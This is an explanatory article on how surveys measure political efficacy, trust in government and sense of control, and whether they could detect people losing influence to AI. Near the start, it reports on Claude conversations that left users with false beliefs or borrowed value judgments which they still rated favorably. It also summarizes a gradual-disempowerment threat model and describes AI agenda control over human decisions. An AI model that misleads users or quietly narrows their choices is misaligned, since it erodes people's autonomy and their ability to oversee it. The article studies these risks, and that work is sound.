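# Surveys of perceived agency, political efficacy and sense of control

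## What do surveys of felt influence measure, and what could they reveal?

Surveys of felt influence record how much say or control people believe they have over government, their work and how their lives turn out. One of the longest series began in 1952, when the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters, first included questions about what political scientists call political efficacy. Psychologists and researchers on working life wrote their own questions, and newer questionnaires cover data collection and AI. Researchers wrote the early political questions mostly to explain who votes and who stays at home. Lately the same questions have gained another possible use, which is to warn that people are losing influence over the economy, the state and their culture. This use depends on whether people would notice the loss and report it to an interviewer.

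*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument that AI could cause such a loss. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has more reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content than one that lives on oil revenue. If AI takes over the work, these systems no longer depend on people, who also become less able to steer them because they have less money to spend and their strikes lose force. Firms and states that insist on keeping humans involved fall behind those that don't. Losses of influence in one system also spread to others, because companies that profit from automation can use the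 money to shape law and opinion. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, even though no AI system ever seized power.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for their shared assumption that technical progress in AI continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Other writers expect a few people, rather than machines, to gain power, a possibility that Kulveit and colleagues also discuss. The difference matters less for a survey of the general public, since most respondents would have lost influence either way.

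### Would people notice?

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." Most of their explanation concerns coordination, but they also describe a milder scenario in which growth and rising incomes mask the shift. People stay rich in absolute terms and elections go on, but decisions depend less and less on what voters want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar state, in which formal authority remains but effective influence is gone. It distinguishes H, the degree of effective human agency at a given time on a scale from 0 to 1, from Q, the probability that people keep meaningful agency or get it back. A survey could at best provide some evidence about H, because whether a loss is permanent depends on institutions and skills that respondents mostly can't see.

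*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence, on a much smaller scale, about whether people notice when they lose influence. It examines conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, that risked leaving users with false beliefs, with value judgments not really their own, or with actions at odds with their values. Users gave these exchanges a thumbs-up more often than the average exchange. According to Anthropic's summary, approval fell below average where users appeared to have acted on judgments or scripts from Claude, and some of them wrote that they regretted it. Users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the exchanges favorably. People who click a feedback button are not a representative sample, and getting bad relationship advice is very different from losing a say in the economy. Still, the last group is the worrying one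 for survey research, because people who misunderstand their situation will also misreport it.

The main reason to ask people how much influence they feel they have is that the alternative measures have gaps too. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation, but their list includes no survey of felt influence. A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that figures on AI adoption do not separate uses that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, knowing that programmers have AI write all their code doesn't tell us whether they gained or lost by it. The post lists signs that might help. People may have become less able to predict what a system will do, or they may be rubber-stamping its decisions, which a tester can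 check by slipping in cases they ought to reject. They may also report the disempowerment themselves.

The post doesn't defend that last item, but there are good reasons to include it. Surveys are cheap to run, they have asked the political questions since well before modern AI, and respondents may report a loss that no economist thought to define. However, surveys capture only what people have noticed.

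### The different things people can feel in control of

Skinner's *A guide to constructs of control* (1996) sorts more than 100 terms from psychology alone, and distinguishes objective control, subjective control and experiences of control. In the same way, actual influence is how far outcomes would change if people wanted or did something different, and felt influence is how much say or control they report. Disempowerment is a loss of actual influence, whether or not the people affected notice it, but not everyone uses the word this way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a definition of lost agency that mentions both "feeling disempowered" and losing the ability to shape one's life, so an expert who rates that risk could have either in mind.

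Felt influence itself comes in several kinds, which differ above all in their object.

| Term | What it means | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Internal political efficacy | The belief that one can understand politics and take part in it competently | The self, as a citizen |
| External political efficacy | The belief that government responds to people like oneself | The government |
| Political trust | The expectation that government or its institutions will act rightly, even unwatched | The government |
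| Locus of control | Whether a person credits events in life to their own actions (internal) or to luck and powerful others (external) | The self and its life |
| Mastery | The belief that one can manage the forces that affect one's life | The self and its life |
| Job control | A worker's freedom to decide how, when and in what order to work | The job |
| Sense of agency | The feeling of causing an action and its effects | The self, in a single act, sometimes through a machine |
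| Digital resignation | Accepting data collection one dislikes because resistance seems pointless | A technology |

Two questions recur in most of the table, which the reference article *Control, Perceived* calls contingency (can anyone control this outcome?) and competence (can I?). In politics, external efficacy roughly corresponds to contingency and internal efficacy to competence, and a person can have one without the other. GESIS, a German institute that develops and tests survey questions, cites a 1970 comparison by Muller in which the two were moderately correlated in the United States and hardly at all in Mexico. The explanation given is that citizens of authoritarian states may well have political skills, and confidence in them, but the government gives them no opportunity to use either. Internal efficacy alone could therefore miss disempowerment, because it can stay high in a country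 where citizens have no influence.

Trust differs from the other measures because a person can have it without having any influence. Shingles (1987), in *New Measures of Subjective Political Efficacy and Political Trust*, follows the sociologist William Gamson in treating trust as the expectation that government will deliver good results whether or not citizens take part, and efficacy as the belief that taking part works. A trusting citizen therefore has less need to act. People who had handed every public decision to a competent and kindly AI administration might report high trust and almost no efficacy, and a survey with only trust questions would miss their loss of influence. Shingles also raises the possibility that the average citizen doesn't make these distinctions and answers out of a general warmth or coldness toward the country.

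Questions about one's own life have a vaguer target. SPARQtools' *Sense of Control* describes a 12-item scale by Lachman and Weaver that covers control over life in general, without naming any institution. *Short form locus of control scale*, from the food-policy research institute IFPRI, records which "powerful others" respondents have in mind. This practice seems worth copying, since it matters a good deal whether respondents mean a husband, a landlord or a piece of software.

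*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much people's sense of influence depends on what they are asked about. The researchers, most of whom work at Google or the research firm Gemic, interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Most described feeling more able to shape their own lives. They rarely felt any more able to affect government, the labor market or the technology itself, and a Berlin participant said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it." The sample is small and consists of early, heavy users, though most were very skeptical about what AI would do to society, and Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the personal gains may be illusory. Even so, these people would probably have answered a general question about control cheerfully and a question about AI policy bleakly.

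### Four combinations

Felt and actual influence can each be high or low, which gives four kinds of people. The four below are invented.

| | High actual influence | Low actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| **High felt influence** | A shop steward whose objections have twice changed the shift schedule, and who expects to win the next round too | A recruiter who approves an AI system's shortlist every morning, believes the choice is hers, and would miss a planted bad candidate |
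| **Low felt influence** | A pensioner who calls voting pointless, in a country where governments protect pensions for fear of voters like him | A villager under a dictatorship who knows that petitions to the governor go unread |

The shop steward and the villager are right about their position. The pensioner is wrong, and would set off a false alarm if surveys were used as a warning. The recruiter should worry users of such surveys more, because the recruiter is also wrong but gives the same answer as the shop steward.

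A little algebra shows why asking more people doesn't help. Let p be the share of the population with high actual influence. Let a be the share of those people who say they have influence, and b the share who say so among everyone else. The survey then finds that a fraction

r = pa + (1 − p)b

of respondents report having influence. The researcher sees r and wants p, but a and b are unknown too. Suppose that a is 80 percent and b is 40 percent. If p falls from 75 to 50 percent, r falls from 70 to 60 percent, and the alarm works. But r falls by the same amount if nobody loses any influence and the people who have it merely grow gloomier, so that a drops to 67 percent. And if p falls to 50 percent while b rises from 40 to 60 percent, perhaps because pleasant AI tools make people without influence feel capable, r stays at exactly 70. A third of the influential people have lost their influence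 and the survey shows no change.

Surveys of felt influence are informative because felt and actual influence can differ, but measuring the gap requires evidence from outside the survey. In politics, that evidence can come from policy responsiveness, the degree to which policy changes when public preferences change. Political scientists have used it to look for places where felt and actual influence differ. Much less evidence of this kind exists for AI. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, says that no widely accepted metrics track the erosion of human agency. It proposes looking at decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, and measuring how small they can get and how many of their members are human. One of the study's three routes to lost agency, agenda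 control, would be very hard to detect through self-report, because AI systems shape which options reach the human decision-makers, who still choose and presumably still feel that they do.

### What the numbers rest on

Everything above takes r at face value, but survey researchers have learned not to, and they first ask who answered. In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a known population, so that each member has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers who take online surveys, usually for pay. GESIS used one in January 2018 to test its Political Efficacy Short Scale, which has four statements, two for each kind of efficacy. The panel company filled quotas so that both the German and British samples matched the German census on age, gender and education. Quotas cannot correct for whatever makes a person join a panel. If people who feel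 powerless also see little point in surveys, the panel will overstate felt influence. Probability samples have the same problem when many of those selected refuse. Careless answers are a separate problem. GESIS dropped 8 percent of its respondents for such things as averaging less than a second per item.

Reliability is the consistency of a measure. GESIS tested it by asking 111 British and 117 German respondents the same questions again roughly three to four weeks later, since answers that change a lot over a month when nothing has happened are mostly noise. Validity is whether the questions measure what they are meant to measure, and a perfectly reliable measure can lack it. Shingles cites a 1968 election survey that found white Americans higher than Black Americans on internal efficacy, although a different survey in 1967 had found the reverse. The likely reason is that the 1968 questions,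 which were meant to measure internal efficacy, picked up external efficacy instead. *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study* (Niemi, Craig and Mattei, 1991) later found that four new questions did measure internal efficacy as a single concept, distinct from external efficacy and from trust.

People will also answer questions they have no view on. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill reported that 70 percent of respondents had picked an opinion on the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had made up. Surveys that ask people how much say they have over AI probably collect some answers like these, because many people have had little reason to think the subject through.

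Many of the classic items are statements to agree or disagree with, and people who are unsure or in a hurry tend to agree. All four GESIS statements are positive ("Politicians care about what ordinary people think"), so someone who agrees out of habit appears politically confident. The same person would appear powerless by agreeing with a statement in the 1987 ANES trial that candidates are "only interested in people's votes, not in their opinions." Using equal numbers of positive and negative statements roughly cancels this effect. Two surveys can differ by several points solely because one uses positive statements and the other uses negative ones.

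This is also why a change of wording breaks a trend. One trust question in the 1987 trial replaced "government" with "people in government" because the older phrase was ambiguous. The new wording may well be better, but if trust had changed in the year of the switch, nobody could have told how much of the change came from the public and how much from the wording. Researchers can bridge the break by asking a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one, though this leaves a smaller sample for each. Otherwise they have to keep the old question with its faults. The level of r means little without a and b, so most of the information is in how r changes over time. The long decline in Americans' external efficacy is visible only because ANES kept asking questions that its own advisers had come to find inadequate.

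## How is political efficacy measured, and how has it changed?

The ANES series began in 1952, when a University of Michigan team under Angus Campbell included a handful of statements about politics in its election survey. In *The Voter Decides* (1954), Campbell, Gurin and Miller reported the results and defined the sense of political efficacy as the feeling that what one person does in politics can make a difference to it. They wanted to explain why people of higher social status vote more. According to Arzheimer's *Political Efficacy* (2008), they reasoned that such people rightly consider themselves more influential, and that people who consider themselves influential take part. The team therefore assumed that felt influence follows actual influence, at least between social classes. Arzheimer adds that they had no overarching theory behind the statements and chose ones that seemed interesting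 and relevant at the time.

ANES later dropped one of the original five. These are the other four, with the short names used below:

- **Officials don't care:** "I don't think public officials care much what people like me think."
- **No say:** "People like me don't have any say about what the government does."
- **Only voting:** people like the respondent have no way except voting to influence how government runs things.
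- **Too complicated:** politics sometimes seems "so complicated that a person like me can't really understand what's going on."

Respondents agree or disagree with each. In all four, agreeing means feeling powerless, so habitual agreement lowers measured efficacy.

### From one feeling to two

Campbell's team treated the answers as signs of a single feeling. In *Political Life* (1959), Robert Lane pointed out that the statements mix a person's image of themselves with their image of the government. A retired civil servant, for example, may understand politics but be sure that nobody in office listens. George Balch tested the idea in 1974 by looking at which answers tend to go together. According to GESIS, he found two components, which became internal efficacy (the image of oneself) and external efficacy (the image of the government).

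Researchers still disagree about whether some statements measure internal or external efficacy. Arzheimer counts "officials don't care" and "no say" as external, and "only voting" and "too complicated" as internal. *Alternative measurement procedures and models for Political Efficacy* (Saris and Torcal, 2009) classes "only voting" as external. That statement is a poor measure either way, because a person who thinks elections work very well could agree with it as readily as a person who thinks nothing works.

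Shingles further divides external efficacy into beliefs about current officeholders and beliefs about the system itself. One statement in the 1987 ANES trial was that too many politicians "think they are our masters." Another was that the people have the final say about how the country is run, whoever is in office. A voter can despise the current politicians and still believe that the next election will remove them. Shingles expected beliefs about the system to be more stable. They are also closer to what a survey would need to measure to detect a permanent loss of influence. "Officials don't care" is mostly about officeholders, while "no say" could be about either.

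Measuring internal efficacy posed a different problem, because someone who says politics is too complicated may be describing politics rather than their own abilities. The four statements that Niemi and colleagues examined in the 1988 survey are about the respondents themselves: whether they feel well qualified to take part in politics, understand the important issues, are as well informed as most people, and could do "as good a job in public office as most other people." The answers were highly consistent with one another, and changing the order of the questions in an experiment did not affect them.

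Saris and Torcal give less weight to consistency. They think a sense of competence is made up of beliefs about separate abilities, such as understanding politics, knowing the facts and being able to argue in public. These need not go together, since many well-informed people dislike speaking at meetings. Questions covering all the abilities might therefore get inconsistent answers and still be a good measure. Saris and Torcal would also drop the agree/disagree format and ask directly, for example, whether the political system allows the respondent to have influence. They report that direct questions measure efficacy much better.

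### How two answers become a score

The long American series uses only two statements, "officials don't care" and "no say." Under the ANES (2026) codebook for its combined data from 1948 onward, agreeing with a statement scores 0, disagreeing scores 100, and neither agreeing nor disagreeing scores 50. The index is the average of the two scores, rounded to a whole number.

A hypothetical nurse answering in 2024 agrees somewhat that officials don't care what people like her think, which scores 0. She neither agrees nor disagrees that people like her don't have any say, which scores 50. Her external efficacy is (0 + 50) / 2 = 25. If she had skipped one statement, her score would be based on the other alone. Someone who agrees strongly with both statements scores 0, and so does someone who agrees only somewhat with both, because the index ignores how strongly people feel.

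The national figure is an average of such scores, and people easily misread it as the percentage of Americans who feel they have a say. If d is the share of answers that disagree and n is the share that choose "neither," the average is roughly

100d + 50n.

An average of 22 could mean that 22 percent of answers rejected the statements and the rest agreed with them, or that 10 percent rejected them, 24 percent were neutral and the rest agreed.

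### The fall since 1952

Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, put average external efficacy at 67.8 in 1952, 46.8 in 2000 and 22.1 in 2024. It rose for a while in the 1990s and has fallen steadily since. Respondents in 1952 had no "neither" option, so they must have disagreed with the statements in about two thirds of their answers. In 2024, respondents disagreed in at most 22 percent of answers.

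Druckman and colleagues compare this with what Americans report about their own lives, which has changed much less. Most of those questions come from the General Social Survey, another long-running American survey. The original scales have three to five points, so the table converts them all to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Measure | Earlier figure | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| External efficacy | 46.8 (2000) | 22.1 | −24.7 |
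| Own health | 68.7 (2000) | 62.3 | −6.3 |
| Happiness | 59.5 (2018) | 51.5 | −8.0 |
| Satisfaction with own finances | 56.0 (2018) | 45.5 | −10.5 |
| Family income compared with others | 48.0 (1972) | 48.0 | 0 |

The personal measures have been fairly stable over the half century as a whole, but less so in the last few years. Satisfaction with personal finances fell by more than ten points in six years, and Druckman and colleagues suggest that inflation and high prices are why it had not recovered by 2024. Still, no personal measure shows a decline like the one in external efficacy, so Americans' weakening belief that government listens isn't simply part of a general gloom.

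The fall has also erased differences between groups. Democrats and Black Americans used to score lower on external efficacy than Republicans and white Americans, but no longer do in the latest data. Men and women hardly differ, although women report less confidence in their own understanding of politics.

No equally long series exists for internal efficacy. The ANES list of trends has an agree/disagree question on whether politics seems too complicated, which stops in 2012, and a version from 2008 onward that asks how often it seems so. Another question, on how well people understand political issues, also starts in 2008. In 2008 and 2012 a random half of respondents got the older agree/disagree version, so a researcher could use those years to link the two series, with some loss of precision. The evidence that Americans have lost faith in their own political abilities since the 1950s is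 therefore much weaker than the evidence that they have lost faith in being heard.

### Could something else explain the fall?

In 1988, ANES first let people answer that they neither agree nor disagree. Some of the people who chose this option would otherwise have disagreed, so it could have lowered the average. If everyone who chose "neither" in 2024 had disagreed instead, each of those answers would have scored 100 instead of 50. That can at most double a person's score, so the 2024 average could not have been higher than 44.2, which is still more than 23 points below 1952. Respondents in 2000 also had the option, so it explains none of the fall since then.

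A wording change is harder to rule out completely. In 1990, and again from 1994 on, ANES shortened "I don't think public officials care much" to the blunter "Public officials don't care much." This may have changed some answers in the 1990s, but the wording was the same in 2000 and 2024.

External efficacy was also falling before either change. In *The Decline of Electoral Participation in America* (1982), Abramson and Aldrich examined the presidential-year surveys from 1952 to 1980 and concluded that weaker attachment to parties and lower external efficacy together probably accounted for most of the fall in turnout.

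People may be more polite about their government to an interviewer than in a web survey. ANES added an online sample in 2012, and on many questions the answers differed so much from the face-to-face ones that the ANES guide to its trends leaves out that year's web respondents. The differences were much smaller from 2016 on, after ANES changed how it recruited people for the web survey. Druckman and colleagues repeated their analysis with only face-to-face interviews and found the same general trend. A face-to-face series has to skip 2020, because about 95 percent of that year's pre-election interviews took place on the web and the rest by video or telephone, according to the *ANES derived variable codebook*. The move to web interviews may have exaggerated the latest part of the decline, but it cannot have caused the 21-point drop before 2000.

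Druckman and colleagues report that the ANES response rate fell from 70 percent in 1976 to 61 percent in 2000 and 33 percent for the face-to-face survey in 2024. A low rate matters only if people who refuse feel differently from those who answer. The 2024 survey shows signs of such bias, since it missed the presidential vote by almost 6 points. But the bias would have to be very large to explain the whole fall in external efficacy since 2000. If a third of the people selected answered and averaged 22, the other two thirds would need to average about 59 for the true level to match that of 2000. Druckman and colleagues suspect that people who refuse may have less trust in institutions. If they also feel less heard, the true level is below 22.

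**Education.** Many more Americans have degrees than in 1952, and graduates have been more likely to reject the "no say" statement, so rising education should have raised average efficacy. *I don't make the rules, part 2* (2021), a post on the social science blog Just the Social Facts, tracks responses to that statement separately for graduates and everyone else. In the early years, over 90 percent of graduates disagreed with it. Because graduates started so close to the maximum, the post compares the ratio of disagreement to agreement, so a drop from 90 to 80 percent counts as a drop from 9:1 to 4:1. By this measure, efficacy fell in both groups, apparently faster among graduates.

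Comparing education groups over time can mislead because their membership changes. In 1952 graduates were a small elite. As college expanded, people who would once have been among the most confident non-graduates became some of the less confident graduates, which can lower the average of both groups even if nobody changes their mind. This movement between groups doesn't change the national average, which fell a long way, and rising education makes that decline more puzzling.

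People feel more heard after their side wins. *The Effects of COVID-19 on External Political Efficacy* lists a recent victory by one's party among the things that can affect efficacy. This matters for any single survey, particularly since ANES has recently asked the two questions after the election, when respondents know the result. It does much less to explain a long decline, because every election produces winners as well as losers, and both parties have won the White House more than once since 2000.

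Even if losing an election hurts more than it used to, that can't fully explain the decline, because winners must feel less heard as well. Suppose half the public won in 2024 and still averaged 46.8, the national figure for 2000. The losing half would then need an average below zero to bring the national average down to 22.1. Democrats and Republicans also scored about the same in 2024, although Republicans had just won the presidency and had historically scored higher. It is still plausible that losing hurts more than it did. Druckman and colleagues report that partisans' average rating of the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 41 in 2000 to 19 in 2024.

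So the decline almost certainly reflects a real change in what people think, though its exact size depends on some of these choices. Its causes are much less clear. In 1976 Michael Robinson blamed television for the sharp drop that began in the late 1960s, and Arzheimer describes the debate that followed as still far from closed. Druckman and colleagues name media, economic inequality and demographic change as possible causes but do not test them. In *A Nation Veering off Course*, Chamberlin, Dai and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 7,000 adults in the United States and found lower efficacy among those who thought the political climate was getting worse and the country was failing its core values. This fits the trend, but feeling ignored may itself lead people to judge the political climate more harshly.

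Americans may also have realized that their influence was always small, or they may have lost influence they once had. Only evidence on policy responsiveness could distinguish these explanations. The index would also be hard to use as a warning about AI. Most of the fall happened before AI systems could have contributed much to it, and an average of 22 leaves little room for another. If people who already score 0 lose more influence, the index can't register it.

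### Other countries and other regimes

The long decline described here is an American finding and may not hold in other democracies. The European Social Survey, which asks the same questions in many countries, began in 2002, so it could only show the later part of such a fall. Differences in wording also limit comparison. In 2002 the survey asked how often politics seems too complicated to understand, while ANES was still asking people to agree or disagree. In results published by the Northern Irish research archive ARK on its *European Social Survey* page, 40 percent answered "regularly" or "frequently" (32 percent of men and 47 percent of women). The gap between men and women is in the same direction as the American one, but the levels can't be compared with the American agree/disagree figures, and one year of data can't show a trend.

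Even when the wording is identical, comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means that a question relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in every group. GESIS found that its four statements met a strict version of this test in Britain and Germany, but those countries are rather similar. Short descriptions of imaginary people can help researchers compare less similar countries.

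The relationship between internal and external efficacy may reveal more about a political system than the level of either alone. Comparing the United States and Mexico, Muller found a moderate correlation between the two in one country and almost none in the other. Muller's *Cross-National Dimensions of Political Competence* (1970) reanalyzed the five-nation survey behind Almond and Verba's *The Civic Culture* (1963), which also covered Britain, West Germany and Italy. Respondents had said, for instance, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried to change an unjust local regulation, and whether they would try. They had also agreed or disagreed that people have no say in government.

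Muller argues that people in a responsive system learn to expect a response, which encourages them to acquire political skills. This explanation is sensible, but it relies heavily on a few countries that differ in many ways besides their regimes. The Mexican sample also left out towns with fewer than 10,000 people. Muller notes that a statement about whether the average person can understand government contributed almost nothing to the efficacy scale in West Germany, Italy and Mexico, so the scale's content was somewhat different there.

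If the explanation is right, when an established democracy stops responding to its citizens, their belief in their own competence (internal efficacy) might hold up for years while their belief in being heard (external efficacy) collapses. The correlation between the two would then weaken. To test this, researchers would first have to correct for question format, because asking about both in the same way makes the answers more similar. Saris and Torcal cite a 2007 analysis in which Saris and Gallhofer made this correction and found that internal and external efficacy were no longer significantly correlated.

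## Does falling trust in government mean that people feel powerless?

Trust in government and political efficacy can change independently, although Americans' trust in their government has fallen about as sharply as their belief that it listens to them.

The usual American survey question about trust in government dates from 1958, when the University of Michigan's election study asked how much of the time people could trust the government in Washington to do what is right. According to The Liberal Patriot's *Thinking Differently About Trust*, 57 percent answered "most of the time," 16 percent "just about always," and 23 percent "some of the time." Pollsters report the first two answers combined as the share who trust the government, so "some of the time" counts as distrust, although someone who thinks the government gets about half its decisions right could reasonably choose it.

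Bell (2025), in *Public Trust in Government*, compiled poll readings of that trust for the Pew Research Center, a polling organization. Trust peaked at 77 percent in 1964 and fell to 36 percent by the end of 1974, after the escalation in Vietnam and the Watergate scandal. It was 25 percent in 1980, 44 percent in 1984 and about 20 percent in 1994, and it reached 60 percent in one poll just after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The latest reading, from September 2025, is 17 percent, among the lowest ever. Single polls are imprecise, however. Two polls taken about two weeks apart in October 2011 gave readings of 20 percent and 10 percent.

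Newer polls with different questions show no recovery in trust. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports record lows on all five of Gallup's trust measures, which cover the government's handling of domestic and international problems and each branch of government.

### Rejecting the system or disliking the people in office

In 1974 two political scientists argued in the *American Political Science Review* about what falling trust in government meant. Arthur Miller's *Political Issues and Trust in Government* covered 1964 to 1970. Miller found distrust both among people who wanted more social change and among people who wanted less, on issues such as Vietnam and racial integration. Both groups disliked the centrist policies that the two parties offered, so voting out the government wouldn't help them. Miller concluded that many Americans were discontented with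 the political system itself. If Miller was right, falling trust is close to a feeling of powerlessness.

Jack Citrin replied that many people who scored as distrustful were still proud of the American form of government and took part in politics about as much as others. He thought they were mostly expressing dislike of the current leaders or repeating a fashionable cynicism. He compared the public to baseball fans who boo the home team during a losing streak, and thought a few wins and some new players might be enough to restore trust. Fashion alone doesn't easily explain why distrust was related to people's views on policy, but dislike of the current leaders might.

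If Citrin was right, people should become more trusting when their own party wins the presidency, whereas on Miller's reading a new president should make little difference. The table uses Bell's compilation to show the percentage of people who trust the government, with independents counted under the party they lean toward.

| Survey | President | President's party | Other party | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
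| October 1964 | Johnson (Democrat) | 80 | 73 | 77 |
| December 1974 | Ford (Republican) | 38 | 36 | 36 |
| October 1984 | Reagan (Republican) | 50 | 41 | 44 |
| October 2004 | Bush (Republican) | 61 | 35 | 46 |
| May 2024 | Biden (Democrat) | 35 | 11 | 22 |
| September 2025 | Trump (Republican) | 26 | 9 | 17 |

The swings in trust between parties support Citrin's view. From May 2024 to September 2025, trust rose by 15 points among Republicans and fell by 26 among Democrats, and the obvious change was in who held office. There was a similar shift even in the period Miller studied. Between 1968 and 1970, as Nixon replaced Johnson, trust fell by 14 points among Democrats and rose by one among Republicans. The swings are larger on Gallup's questions. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Public trust in government shifts depending on which party holds power* reports that Republicans' trust in the executive branch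 rose by 83 points in a year, while overall trust stayed about the same.

The swings now affect trust in information that ought to be neutral. In polling by AP-NORC (2026), the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 percent between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent. Some of this could be a sensible response to changes at the agencies, but probably not all of it.

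However, party can't explain most of the long decline. In 2025 the president's own side trusted the government far less than the opposing side did in 1964. If the gap between the parties had stayed at seven points, as in 1964, and the president's side had still fallen to 26 percent, the national figure in 2025 would have been about 22 percent instead of 17. The wider gap therefore accounts for only about five points of a 60-point fall. People can also lose trust while their own party is in power. The Daily Beast's *Trust in US Government Falls to Record Low, Fox News Poll Finds* reports that distrust among Republicans rose from 48 to 63 percent in the year to June 2026, under a Republican president.

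So Citrin seems right about the short run, and Miller was at least right that something more lasting was going on. But the 1958 question can't show whether people were rejecting the system. A voter who thinks nearly all politicians are self-serving may still want to keep the constitution and the elections exactly as they are, and could give the same answer as a voter who has given up on democracy.

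Partisan swings in trust may also reflect people's sense that their side has influence. In Pew Research Center's *The American People Are in a Sour Mood* (2026), the share of Republicans who said their side was mostly winning on the issues that matter to them rose from 15 percent in 2024 to 60 percent in early 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 36 to 10 percent. But a person can feel that their side is winning and still think no official cares about people like them. In 2024, external efficacy was about equally low in both parties, even though Democrats were more likely to say their side was winning.

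### Elected politicians and the police

Researchers long disagreed about whether trust was falling in other democracies, partly because they studied different countries, periods and institutions. In *A Crisis of Political Trust?*, Valgarðsson and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the matter by pooling 3,377 surveys from 143 countries. The surveys, conducted between 1958 and 2019, all used some form of random sampling and had about 5.3 million respondents in total.

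The surveys had different questions and answer scales, so the researchers first reduced every answer to trust or no trust. They then used a statistical model that treats a country's true level of trust as unobserved and changing from year to year, and each survey as an imperfect measure of it. The model adjusts for questions that regularly get more trusting answers than others. Otherwise, a country could appear to become more trusting merely because a survey with such a question had started there. For the worldwide trends, Valgarðsson and colleagues used only the 89 countries that were democracies for most of the period.

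They found that trust in parliaments and governments had fallen while trust in the police and the civil service had risen. A simpler regression on the same data puts the changes between 1990 and 2019 at roughly:

- **Parliament:** down 8 points
- **Government:** down 7 points
- **Civil service:** up 5 points
- **Police:** up 12 or 13 points

Trust in courts and the legal system showed no clear worldwide trend. The directions of the changes in trust are more certain than their sizes, since another method put the fall for parliaments at 18 points. Countries also varied widely around the average. Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies, including France, Brazil and South Korea, and rose in only six (Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland). In most of the others it fluctuated without a clear trend.

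Within a country, changes in trust in parliament had little to do with changes in trust in the police. People have come to trust elected politicians less and, in many places, unelected officials more. This makes trust hard to use as a measure of how much influence people feel they have, because ordinary citizens have very little direct say over how the police work.

The United States may be becoming an exception, at least for courts. Jones reports record low trust in the judicial branch too, and *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world*, a News Minute article on the pooled study, mentions a recent American decline in trust in the legal system.

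### How closely trust goes with having a say

The best recent evidence on trust and felt influence together comes from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. Its latest Trust Survey, conducted mostly in the autumn of 2025, covered 33 member countries but not the United States. Most countries used online samples filled by quota (OECD, *Drivers of trust over time*, 2026), so the results have the usual weaknesses of such samples. Respondents rated their trust in each institution from 0 to 10, and the OECD counts 6 or more as trust. On average, 40 percent trusted their national government, compared with 46 percent for local government, 54 percent for courts, 63 percent for the police and 66 percent for the armed forces.

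The survey also asked how much the political system allows "people like you to have a say in what the government does," which is close to the classic question on external efficacy. Only 31 percent gave a 6 or more. OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) compares trust in the national government between groups:

| Comparison | Trust in first group | Trust in second group | Gap |
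|---|---|---|---|
| Feels people like them have a say, or not | 69% | 22% | 47 points |
| Feels confident about taking part in politics, or not | 55% | 28% | 27 points |
| Backed a party now in government, or not | 54% | 28% | 26 points |
| No financial worries, or some | 53% | 35% | 18 points |

Trust is therefore linked more closely to feeling heard than to party or money, and much more closely than to feeling competent. The gap in the first row was at least 36 points in every member country.

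The correlation doesn't show that governments could earn trust by giving people more say, though the OECD recommends roughly that and may well be right. Trust could come first, since a person who approves of what the government does may assume that it is listening, or something else could produce both.

Party support explains only about 4 points of the 47-point gap in trust between people who feel they have a say and everyone else, so the other 43 need another explanation. People who backed a governing party are more likely to trust the government, by 26 points, and more likely to feel they have a say (38 percent against 25). The averages imply that they make up about 56 percent of those who feel they have a say and about 41 percent of everyone else. Multiplying that 15-point difference in party support by the 26-point difference in trust gives a gap of about 4 points.

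The OECD also ran regressions that compare people in the same country with similar backgrounds, the same party alignment and a similar level of trust in other people, and those who felt heard still tended to trust government more. But these regressions can only adjust for causes that the survey measured. Both questions use a scale from 0 to 10 on which high numbers are positive, so someone who habitually picks high numbers will look both trusting and heard. Controlling for trust in other people probably removes some of this effect, but not all. Controls also can't show whether trust or feeling heard came first. It would be more convincing to give some randomly chosen towns a binding vote on part of their budget and see whether trust rose more there than elsewhere.

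### Trust without influence, and influence without trust

People can trust a government they don't influence. In the OECD survey, a majority trusted the national government in eight countries (Australia, Canada, Iceland, Korea, Luxembourg, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland). Switzerland was the only one where a majority also felt they had a say.

Distrusting government while still feeling able to influence it can be healthy. Voters who distrust politicians have reason to read the news, demand audits and keep the power to vote them out. The OECD calls this "skeptical trust" and considers it normal that people trust the police more than the institutions where politicians argue. Distrust may also lead people to use their influence by voting for different parties. OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports that 68 percent think voting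 has a moderate or significant influence on what government does, more than twice the share who feel they have a say. Many people apparently believe that they can help remove a government but can't influence what it does between elections.

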